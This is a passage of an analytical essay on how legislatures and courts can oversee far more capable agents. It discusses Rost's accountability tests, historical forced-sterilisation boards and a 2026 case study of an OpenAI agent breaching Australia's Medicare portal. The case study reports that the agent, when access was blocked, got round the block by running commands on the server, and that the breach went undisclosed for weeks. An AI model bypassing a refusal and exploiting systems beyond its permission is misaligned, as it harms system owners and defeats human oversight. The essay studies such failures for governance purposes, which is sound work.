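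Some authors think citizens need less explanation than Rost supposes. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people can judge whether officials are using a complex AI model properly without knowing its technical details. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients, and an explanation of its decisions showed that it was applying rules it should not have applied. Where nobody can explain each decision, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests relying instead on stable published principles, short letters giving reasons, and a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered.

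These substitutes work well against secrecy. If a farmer receives a letter refusing him treated seed because his land is too close to a river, he can look up the rule and measure the distance. But a system whose reasoning nobody could follow might write a clear letter that didn't give its real reasons, and nobody could check the stated reasons against the real ones.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, also thinks that a rough explanation is not enough. He describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to any free space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher argues that people need to know more than this about a system that can coerce them, and should be able to examine the factors behind its decisions. He doubts that expert reviewers would solve the problem, since citizens and courts would then have to defer to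 the reviewers.

Rost thinks the most promising alternative comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have reason to do, whether or not they understand its reasoning. Citizens would then judge the agent by its results. For example, the council could plant treated seed in half the country's districts, chosen at random, and compare the harvests with those in the other half without knowing how the treatment worked.

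But the council would still have to decide what to measure. The seed might raise yields while making the grain less nutritious, and the researchers might be the only people who would think to check. Rost sees a regress here, because overseers need good measures to judge the agent, and may need the agent's abilities to tell whether those measures are good. He suggests restricting such agents to areas where people can assess results. Crop yields might qualify, while a plan to reshape the economy probably wouldn't.

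### How a mandate grows

An agent that obeyed every order could still end up deciding much more than its overseers had intended. Rost describes three ways in which this could happen:

1. Legislators see that the agent does one job well, and freely give it others.
2. In a crisis, the agent goes beyond its mandate, and legislators approve afterwards because it succeeded.
3. The boundaries between policy areas are vague, and an agent that notices how they are connected has a reason to extend its work.

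Suppose the invented council votes once in each six-year term to hand its researchers a tenth of the decisions it still makes. It might begin with seed safety, then add farm subsidies and food prices. After seven terms, the council would make fewer than half of its original decisions, although no single vote would have handed over much.

Ordinary experts' mandates also grow. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank of England bought bonds on a huge scale, a policy called quantitative easing. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee reported that the Bank's balance sheet grew from about 5% of national output to about 50% by late 2021. According to the UK Parliament's summary of the committee's report, this blurred the line between monetary policy, set by the Bank, and fiscal policy, set by the government. Ministers also gave the Bank more matters to consider, including climate change.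 The committee found that parliamentary scrutiny had not kept pace, and recommended cutting back the Bank's remit and reviewing it every five years.

Rost proposes a different remedy for each kind of growth. A constitution could make it hard to delegate new powers, legislators could write the rules for a crisis in advance, and an independent body could settle disputes about boundaries. He warns that such checks need real force. In the European Union, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law deals with something better left to member states. If the objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission must reconsider, but it can still go ahead. Objections first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because too few governments supported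 it.

A fixed expiry date would be a stronger safeguard than a warning. If the researchers' authority over food prices ended every five years unless the council voted to renew it, the council could get its power back by doing nothing. But if nobody outside the laboratories still knew how to set food prices by then, councillors would probably vote to renew it.

### When the checks fail together

Rost's central claim is that checks that are now independent would fail together under a radical gap, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge the agent's work. Suppose three bodies examine the researchers, and each misses 30% of abuses. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same abuse only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If they always fail together, they miss 30%, the same as one body alone.

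Real checks would usually fall between these two cases. Suppose that one abuse in five is too subtle for any of the three bodies to notice, and that each body independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each body still misses 30% of all abuses, but together they miss about 20%, which is closer to the worst case than to the best. A fourth body of the same kind would hardly help, because it would miss the same subtle abuses.

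A different kind of check would help much more. Suppose the council also tracks hospital admissions near the treated fields, and that this reveals half of all abuses, however subtle. The share of abuses that everyone misses would fall from 20% to 10%. So a council overseeing much cleverer people should look for checks that don't depend on following their reasoning, even crude ones.

Rost probably exaggerates how independent checks are today. The Lords committee noted that other central banks also failed to foresee high inflation, and it heard evidence that central bankers everywhere thought too much alike. A legislator who compared the Bank of England's forecasts with those of other central banks might have been wrongly reassured. Shared training and models can make checks fail together even when the gap in capability is bounded. The problem Rost describes has therefore already begun, and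 a radical gap looks less like a sudden break.

### Whether the tests guarantee the answer

One objection is that Rost's tests come from theories that value public reasons and popular control, so an agent nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that if the tests were rigged, everything would fail them, but existing institutions get varied results. Sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy test, central banks largely pass the accountability test, and emergency powers strain corrigibility.

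This reply doesn't go far enough. Some people exceed a two-metre height limit and others don't, but every adult giraffe does. Similarly, the usual checks may work on some people and not others, but they are bound to fail under a radical gap, because Rost defines such a gap by the overseers' inability to judge the work.

His better reply is to admit where the tests come from and ask, for each failure, whether the agent or the test is at fault. Someone who cared only about good results could reject the demand for public reasons, but they would still want to know whether the results were good and what would happen if the system broke down. Even an absolute monarch would want to be able to dismiss an adviser. The findings on corrigibility and resilience are therefore hard to dismiss as democratic prejudice, while those on legitimacy and non-domination will persuade only people who already accept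 the values behind them.

### What carries over to enhanced people

Rost writes about a superintelligent system that governs. The 200 researchers are human and, at least officially, do as the council tells them, so his conclusions apply only partly to them.

The argument about incomprehensible reasoning applies least well to the enhanced researchers, who have human brains. Most of the gains that people hope for, such as better memory and concentration, would let them reach conclusions sooner or hold more in mind at once, so others could often follow the same steps more slowly. Danaher borrows Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which goes at most slightly beyond the best human performance so far, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. He suggests that modest enhancement, if everyone could have it, might help citizens keep up with human experts, but not with algorithms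 that work in ways no human could follow. This implies that a modestly enhanced expert would be easier to oversee than such an algorithm, though a radically enhanced one might not be.

Overseers who can understand an argument may still be too slow to check it in time. If the researchers produce a safety argument in a week and an unenhanced team needs two years to check it, the council can't follow the argument before the planting season. The council could wait, which wouldn't help if the argument were truly incomprehensible, but it would have to decide whether the check was worth giving up two years of larger harvests. It could also ask the researchers to write for slower readers, as mathematicians do when they spell out the steps in a proof.

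Enhanced people would also be much easier to stop than a superintelligent system. They need food, sleep and medical care, and their laboratories need electricity and cleaners. Their homes and salaries depend on laws that other people enforce. A superintelligent system might copy itself, while a group of 200 enhanced people would stay the same size for a long time. Enhanced people also have careers and families to lose, so they meet the conditions that Rost thinks kept Roman dictators in check.

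But the public could come to depend on the researchers too. Suppose the treated seed adds $100 million a year to the harvest, only its inventors can keep it resistant to new diseases, and training replacements would take three years. Dismissing the team would cost the country about $300 million, so a council that counted only the money would tolerate any abuse that did less damage than that. If a second team could take over within six months, dismissal would cost about $50 million. The council should therefore start training replacements before it has any reason to dismiss anyone.

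Dismissed researchers would also keep their abilities. A team that lost its public laboratory might join a private company or move abroad, where the council would have no authority over it. Shutting down an artificial system would at least stop its work, unless a copy was running elsewhere. Enhanced people, unlike any existing AI system, can also vote, stand for office and campaign against the councillors who dismissed them.

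### Whether rival agents could check one another

Rost considers a single system because it is the simplest case, and he concedes that several systems with different aims might do better on resilience and non-domination. He thinks any workable proposal would need several agents that check one another. The council could try this by giving two enhanced teams a veto over each other's projects.

Suppose that each team wrongly approves 30% of the other's dangerous projects, and that an independent third team does the same. If a project needed approval from both reviewers, only 9% of dangerous projects would get through. But if each reviewer also blocked 10% of safe projects, the two together would block 19%. When the danger is poisonous seed, the extra rejections are probably justified. However, if the reviewers had trained at the same institute and used the same models, as central bankers often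 do, they might both approve most of the same dangerous projects.

Giving rivals a veto has an advantage over asking them for advice, because the council doesn't have to decide which of them is right. If they disagree, the project doesn't go ahead. This works when doing nothing is safe. In an epidemic, where delay kills people, the council would have to choose between two experts whose reasoning it couldn't understand.

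The council could also employ enhanced people or an AI system to advise it. Danaher is doubtful about a similar proposal, under which every citizen would have an artificial assistant to help them understand the algorithms that affect their lives. He cites chess tournaments in which people played with computers as partners, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. An adviser might likewise help the council most when the councillors stopped questioning it, but they would then be relying on the adviser instead of the researchers.

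Rivalry between superintelligent systems would not give the citizens much control either. A small country between two hostile empires may be safe while each stops the other from invading, but it will be in danger if they make peace. On Pettit's view, its people are not free, because their safety depends on a quarrel they can't control. Citizens who relied on rival systems would be in much the same position. The council would have more control over rival teams of enhanced people, because it could cut off both teams' salaries if they began to work together.

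## Protecting people from the overseeing body

A council that can cut off 200 people's salaries, close their laboratories and decide who else may have an enhancement could also misuse those powers. It might punish a researcher for embarrassing it, or restrict people only because they had become more intelligent than others. American states once forcibly sterilised people for their supposed lack of mental ability, even though the procedure included hearings and appeals.

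### The sterilisation boards

Indiana passed the first law for the forced sterilisation of "unfit" people in 1907, and 30 states eventually had such laws. By the 1960s, states had sterilised some 66,000 Americans against their will, according to Ronald Bailey's Reason article *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*. Supporters of these laws believed that "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence, ran in families and burdened everyone else.

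*Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that upheld Virginia's sterilisation law, describes the procedure the law required. The superintendent of a state institution who wanted to sterilise an inmate had to send a sworn petition to the institution's own board of directors, explaining why. The inmate and a guardian received notice and could attend the hearing. The board had to put the evidence in writing, and either side could appeal to the county court.

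Reason's *Sterilized by the State* recounts that Carrie Buck, a young woman, was raped by her foster mother's nephew and became pregnant, and that her foster parents then sent her to the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded. The colony's board approved a request from its superintendent, A. S. Priddy, to sterilise her. Two Virginia courts and then the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, praised the law's "very careful provisions" against abuse and wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Buck, her mother and her daughter.

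The appeal was not a real contest. Lombardo's *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* shows that the law's own supporters brought the case to test it. Rooted in Rights' *Three Generations* (2011) reports that Buck's lawyer believed the law was necessary and deliberately defended her badly. It also reports that there was no feeblemindedness in her family. Buck's daughter later made her school's honour roll. The case record reproduced by The New Atlantis (2013) includes an expert's analysis of Buck's heredity, which assumed that the facts Priddy had supplied were true.

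Any competent doctor or teacher could have assessed Buck, so these reviewers did not face a capability gap. They still all failed, because they relied on the same man's account and nobody in court had a reason to dispute it.

Even a correct diagnosis would not have justified the operation. The ruling also did harm far beyond Virginia. Defendants at the Nuremberg trials cited it to excuse Nazi sterilisation experiments, and the Supreme Court has never overturned it, according to Georgia State University (2014). In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the court did strike down a law for sterilising habitual criminals, because the law exempted white-collar crimes such as embezzlement. But other states continued to sterilise people by force, and Bailey reports that the last forced sterilisation took place in Oregon in 1981.

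The 200 researchers are at the other end of the range of ability and would probably notice if their lawyer was working for the other side. But they would be a small minority whom others might fear, and officials would again be sorting citizens by how well their minds worked.

### A machine that prevents only grave wrongs

Virginia's officials were wrong about Buck and had a programme to defend. Would control over people's minds still be objectionable if the controller made no mistakes and had no interests of its own? Persson and Savulescu, who support moral enhancement because they fear that a few people could soon kill millions, describe a hypothetical case of such a controller.

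*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, and makes the person change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil. They don't expect anyone to build the machine, and they don't call it a moral enhancement, since it leaves people's motives no better than before.

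If the invented country had a God Machine, a researcher who decided to poison the harvest would find that she no longer wanted to.

Persson and Savulescu, in a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, argue that the law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine would only make them impossible. They think the absence of victims would outweigh any loss this involves.

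Harris objects that there is no virtue in doing what you must. He says that people need the "freedom to fall", a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Persson and Savulescu reply with the example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. They argue that he stays freely, and that someone who never considers murder likewise deserves full credit for her decency, even if a machine would have stopped her. Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that someone whose passport the government has secretly cancelled has lost a freedom, even if she never tries to travel.

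Both examples are convincing because they concern different things. The man acts freely in staying, but he isn't free to leave. Similarly, the machine removes an option without necessarily making good conduct worthless. How much that matters depends on the option, since the freedom to torture a child is worth far less than the freedom to travel.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that restricting what people can do differs from changing what they want, since someone who can't act on an immoral motive may still have it. A lock on the poison cabinet leaves a researcher free to decide to poison people, while the God Machine changes that decision. If Harris is right that choosing matters, the council should prefer measures that restrict actions, such as locks, to those that change motives or decisions.

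Harris also asks who would review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, which could reclassify borderline acts. Some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, would stay on the forbidden list permanently. If the assembly's members were about to remove such an act from the list, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by saying that Germans democratically elected Hitler in 1933. But the president appointed him chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free national election.

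A permanent list would also make any mistakes in it permanent. Suppose it forbade every such killing, and legislators later wanted to let surgeons separate conjoined twins when only one could survive. They would be unable to allow the operation, even if they had excellent reasons.

### Domination without interference

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks the God Machine would take away people's freedom altogether, even that of people it never touched. They would be like the slave with a kind master in Pettit's account of freedom. The techniques that stop a murder could also control any other motive, so everyone would live under a power that could reshape their wishes.

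Persson and Savulescu could reply that a machine built to prevent only murder and similar crimes has no such power. That depends on whether anyone can change its settings. If nobody can, its mistakes can't be corrected. But any person or body able to change the settings has power over everyone's mind. On Pettit's view, democratic control would normally help, since laws need not dominate citizens who effectively control them. But citizens can't be sure they control a machine that can change what they want from it.

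The council could dominate its researchers with much simpler technology. Suppose their enhancement wears off without a monthly injection, which only the council supplies. If it could withhold the injection whenever it liked, researchers would try not to offend the councillors, and might keep quiet about a failed safety test. The council would have to give up this power, not just promise to use it reasonably. It could, for instance, let a court decide when it may stop the supply.

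### Whose idea of a good person

Sparrow also objects that a state programme of moral enhancement would commit the state to moral perfectionism, the promotion of a particular ideal of character. He accepts that almost everyone condemns murder, rape and torture. But people disagree about how to rank altruism, justice and other virtues, and the state would have to choose a ranking. Choosing by democratic vote would still impose the majority's ideal on everyone else. In his paper on egalitarianism, Sparrow adds that stronger altruism might make it harder to meet special obligations to family or fellow believers, to succeed in business, or to live as a contemplative monk while others suffer injustice.

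Huang (2020), in *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement*, shares Sparrow's worry but thinks his argument would also rule out compulsory moral education. Adults reward small children with sweets and praise for being honest, long before the children can assess the reasons for honesty. Even a school that teaches pupils to think for themselves promotes autonomy, which some traditions value less than obedience. Sparrow admits that one could criticise a society-wide programme of moral education in the same way.

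His better argument is that teaching differs from treatment. A teacher owes pupils reasons, and a pupil may one day find a good reply to them. Someone who puts a drug in the water supply is treating people as objects, and needs to consider only whether the drug works. But this argument doesn't save the charge of perfectionism, because it is an objection to the method, not the ideal.

Huang would ask how "thick" the ideal is. People with very different values can share a thin ideal. She draws on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which aims to give people the means to pursue their own goals without telling them which to pursue. For example, Gandhi on hunger strike could eat and chose not to, while a widow starving in a famine had no choice. An ideal that requires people to obey their parents even against their own moral judgement is thicker, because many reasonable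 people reject it. By this test, Huang finds current proposals for moral enhancement too thick. The hormone oxytocin, for instance, seems to increase altruism mainly towards one's own group.

Huang also asks whether people can later revise what others have instilled in them. Pupils who learn about altruism from the Good Samaritan can compare the story with others and reject its lesson. This is probably the more useful test for a council, since nearly any trait will seem thick to somebody. The test doesn't always favour education over drugs, because a pill that wears off overnight may be easier to reject than a strict upbringing. But a drug that changes someone's motives might remove the wish to stop taking it. If the council offered its researchers an altruism drug, it should therefore wait until the effects had worn off before asking them whether to continue.

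### Whether majorities should decide at all

Bailey would keep most of these questions away from voters. He argues against Hughes, who wants democracies to guide the development of enhancement. Bailey's argument relies on John Rawls's idea of a reasonable comprehensive doctrine, a coherent view of life that people can hold without being unreasonable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and nobody can settle the matter for everyone.
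2. It is therefore wrong to use political power to suppress a reasonable doctrine.
3. Transhumanism is a reasonable doctrine.
4. Therefore, majorities should not stop people from enhancing themselves merely because they disapprove.

Bailey supports this with a long list of things democracies have forbidden. By the 1920s, 38 American states had banned marriage between black and white people, and in 1965 Connecticut still banned married couples from using contraception. In Britain, the HFEA in 2002 refused to let Michelle and Jayson Whitaker choose an embryo whose tissue matched that of their sick son. They went to the United States, and their new baby's umbilical cord supplied the stem cells for the older boy's treatment. Bailey would limit regulators to judging safety and effectiveness, and to protecting people from force and fraud. He also opposes compulsory enhancement, which he fears a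 majority might favour to make workers more productive.

This history is a good reason to distrust majorities, but it supports some of Bailey's conclusions better than others. The sterilisation boards had people sterilised against their will, so their record is stronger evidence for a right to refuse enhancement than for a right to buy it. Taking a decision away from voters doesn't guarantee a better one, since Buck lost in court. Elected governments and their regulators can also change course, as the HFEA did when it relaxed its rule on tissue matching in 2004.

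The best answer to Bailey is that enhancement may endanger other people. If Persson and Savulescu are right about the danger of mass murder, the decision to become much cleverer is not purely private. The state can restrict it for that reason without endorsing any ideal of the good life, because people have reason to avoid being murdered whatever their ideal is. Bailey can hardly object in principle, since he allows the state to prevent force.

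Supporters of forced sterilisation also appealed to risks for others. Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. A council that restricts people because they are dangerous therefore needs evidence of the danger, and should use the mildest measure that works.

Suppose one enhanced person in 10,000 would commit mass murder, and a psychological test identifies 90% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If the council tested all 200 researchers, it would flag about ten harmless people, though there would be only a 2% chance that the group included a would-be murderer. Locking up dangerous organisms would protect the public without making the council guess who might commit murder.

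### Judicial review and appeals

Judicial review lets a court strike down an official decision or a law that breaks a higher rule. Virginia had judicial review and still sterilised Buck. A court that had appointed its own expert might well have stopped the sterilisation by exposing the false diagnosis. Such an expert would not have helped someone whose diagnosis was correct, because the judges accepted the policy itself. Courts can also withdraw protections they once gave. Bailey's list of rights that courts had secured includes abortion, which the US Supreme Court stopped protecting in 2022.

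Judges reviewing the invented council's decisions should hear evidence from someone who doesn't work for the council or the laboratory. The timing of their review should depend on whether a mistake could be reversed. The council could halt a planting at once and defend its order in court a week later, but it should need a ruling before it removed a researcher's implant.

Judicial review can test the rules for everyone, while an individual appeal can test the council's decision about one person. Buck had a right of appeal, but her opponents controlled both sides of the case. An independent lawyer with money for an expert would have prevented that. The enhanced researchers should therefore choose their own lawyers, and the state should pay if they can't. Any order that permanently affects a person's body should go to appeal automatically, because many people in institutions would not have known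 how to begin an appeal.

Enhanced people might win appeals simply by arguing better than the council's lawyers. The court could reduce this risk by asking a rival enhanced team for a written critique, which the court's own expert could check. It could also leave a temporary ban in place during the appeal, so that a researcher who kept inventing new arguments would gain nothing from the delay.

### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

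A narrow mandate lists what an overseeing body may do and forbids everything else. Virginia's mandate was narrow in one respect, as it let the boards sterilise only inmates of state institutions. The Supreme Court held that leaving out everyone else didn't make the law invalid. This limit protected people outside the institutions, but not Buck once her foster parents had sent her to the Colony. A mandate that let the directors house and treat inmates, but never sterilise them against their will, would have prevented the abuse.

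The council's mandate should also limit its powers, not just the number of people under them. It could set goals for publicly funded research, close an unsafe laboratory and stop a salary. It should have no power over researchers' votes, marriages or children, and it should not be able to alter their minds without their consent. An ordinary law would be weak protection because a legislature could repeal it, and Virginia's legislature gave the boards their power deliberately. The limits would have to be in a constitution that parliament couldn't change by a simple majority.

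Expiry dates work more slowly. If Virginia's 1924 law had been set to expire after five years, it would still have been in force when the Supreme Court ruled against Buck in 1927. Legislators would probably have renewed it at first, since such laws were popular. But an expiry date might have prevented many of the later sterilisations, because opponents could have ended the law by blocking a renewal instead of having to win a vote for repeal.

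Expiry dates could limit the council's orders, as they can limit emergency powers. A ban on a researcher's project, for example, might lapse after a year unless the council produced new evidence. But an expiry date can't undo an operation, so no temporary power should authorize permanent changes to anyone's body.

### No duties based on ability alone

The last safeguard would forbid the state from imposing duties or restrictions on people merely because of how able they are. It would have removed the main ground for sterilising Buck, even if she really had been feebleminded. This makes it stronger than an honest appeal, which could only have corrected the diagnosis. It would not have stopped every sterilisation, since Oklahoma's law targeted people for their crimes.

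Under the rule, the council couldn't order an enhanced schoolteacher to join a laboratory on the grounds that she would be the best person to study dementia, or make her report her movements on the grounds that she was clever enough to design a poison. If she handled poisons, she would have to follow the same safety rules as anyone else, and if she took a job in a public laboratory, she would have to accept its conditions.

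The council could act on evidence of a plan, and it could license dangerous materials, equipment and experiments before anyone misused them. These powers are a reply to the objection, which Persson and Savulescu might raise, that this approach leaves the public exposed until a dangerous person does something. The objection would be much stronger if enhancement let people cause a catastrophe with ordinary kitchen items. The council would then have a reason to control access to the enhancement itself, which is easier to defend than placing special duties on people who already have it.

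The hardest cases would be conditions attached to the enhancement. The council might require every recipient to work for the state for 20 years and say the duty came from a contract, not from their ability. It could test that claim by asking whether it would require the same of an unenhanced person who received equally expensive training. If it would require only five years from that person, the other 15 would need a better justification than the recipient's greater ability.

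## What public bodies have managed with artificial agents

Nobody has yet had to supervise a greatly enhanced researcher, but governments have begun to deal with AI agents, which can plan and carry out a task with little human involvement, such as finding figures online and writing them up. These agents are a partial test of whether public bodies can oversee something more capable than their own staff, because they outperform most people only at some tasks.

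So far, public bodies have held companies to account, not agents. An agent that breaks a rule isn't fined and doesn't lose its reputation, so either its developer answers for it or nobody does. This adds a link to the chain of delegation. Citizens delegate to a government, which supervises the company that runs the agent. A minister can question the company's executives, but they may not know why the agent acted as it did.

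### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and researchers use its statistics portal to look up totals, such as spending on a type of treatment. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an unreleased agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the portal.

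When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
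| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers to a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
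| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations | 145 |

The public waited 98 days to learn of the breach. OpenAI didn't know about it for up to 55 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government. The agency had OpenAI's email for the last 14 days.

### Who saw the breach

On Bovens's account, accountability begins with a forum that can see what happened, but the Australian government did not see the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, another American technology company, led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs.

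The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and they read it about 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that the breach didn't come up at the meeting.

What officials knew also kept changing. In September, Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public. Services Australia reviewed its own records to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted, so the government did not have to rely only on the company's word.

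None of this required an agent that officials couldn't understand. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", and the portal was an old system that the government already wanted to replace. Staff lacked information more than ability, and they confirmed the flaw within days once they knew where to look.

Their slowness is more worrying. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). If that is right, Services Australia left the email unread for about three times as long as a hostile agent would have needed to exploit a newly found flaw.

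### Who had to explain it

Kwon appeared before a committee of 12 MPs and senators from the governing party, the opposition and independents. Altman declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

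The committee could judge these answers easily because they gave ordinary reasons for human decisions. OpenAI's public explanation of the agent's conduct was much less detailed. A spokesperson said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". This does not explain why the agent bypassed a refusal when it could have reported that the figures were unavailable.

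In one exchange, an executive was wrong about his own company's use of AI. Aaron Violi, an opposition member, asked whether AI had written the notification email. Kwon said he didn't think so but offered to check. Guardian Australia then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to draft parts of it, though people had checked the final version. The mistake was minor, but the committee might not have learned of it without the newspaper's report.

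The government also had to explain itself. In November it released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. In one message, a member of the responsible minister's staff suggested contacting Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This supports Bovens's point that people behave differently when they expect a hearing.

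The messages are less reassuring about openness, because they show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. That would have given both the overseer and the company a say in what citizens learned. The government has also withheld the full report of its review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Citizens can read the recommendations but can't check the findings behind them.

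### What sanction followed

OpenAI has faced no formal penalty. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly. He described the direct effects of the breach as minor, so a heavy penalty might have been excessive anyway.

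Bovens would count the damage to OpenAI's reputation as a consequence. The company published an apology, sent a senior executive to Sydney and announced an Australian task force. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 84 days. But OpenAI chose the remedy itself, and one quick report doesn't show that the alarm catches most breaches.

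### What Australia plans to change

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations, though several only ask it to consider something. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases of "misaligned behaviour", where a system acts in ways its developers did not intend. Ministers also plan to create a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and to have the AI Safety Institute independently test new models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

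A reporting deadline would have helped only in part. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of discovering the breach, its email would have arrived on about day 58 instead of day 84. The deadline would not have shortened the 55 days before the discovery, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to look for breaches. Australia would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. One duty it is considering, to keep security controls in place throughout development, might include monitoring.

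Companies also need a reason to report what they find. Suppose admitting a breach costs a company $10 million in lost business, and getting caught hiding one costs $50 million in total. If outsiders would discover a hidden breach 10% of the time, hiding it costs $5 million on average, so the company saves money by staying silent. Reporting becomes less expensive only if the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Kwon's admission suggests that the actual chance was low in the Medicare case.

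The government could instead reduce the cost of admitting a breach, and another recommendation is that it explore protections for developers who disclose incidents. If these protections brought the cost down to $4 million, a 10% chance of discovery would be enough. But a company that expects leniency for reporting a breach has less reason to prevent one.

Ministers are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their AI models from acting harmfully, if the models then do so. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". This is a sensible way to avoid the capability gap, because a court would judge the company's precautions and wouldn't have to follow the agent's reasoning.

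It would still have to know which precautions were possible, and the companies know the most about that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

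### Laws, an accord and pledges

The European Union already has stronger powers, which on paper cover all three parts of accountability. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

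The Act also makes developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents, but it defines these by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. If an agent broke into a portal and read only statistics and file names, that might not count. Australia's broader proposal would cover misaligned behaviour whether or not it hurt anyone. This seems better, since a harmless breach can be a sign that more serious ones could follow.

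Illinois has taken another approach with a law on audits. An audit is closer to a police patrol than to a fire alarm, so it can reveal poor controls before an agent does damage. But auditors who see only a company's written policies would learn little about what its agents do during training.

The American federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it wouldn't be fined, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a federal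 "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this commitment on 12 September, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could be more useful than a reporting deadline in a case like Medicare's, because they might notice a breach before the company did. But they depend on the company's invitation, so unless a law gave them a right to stay, the company could restrict what they see or end the arrangement just when they found something embarrassing.

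### Where measurement runs out

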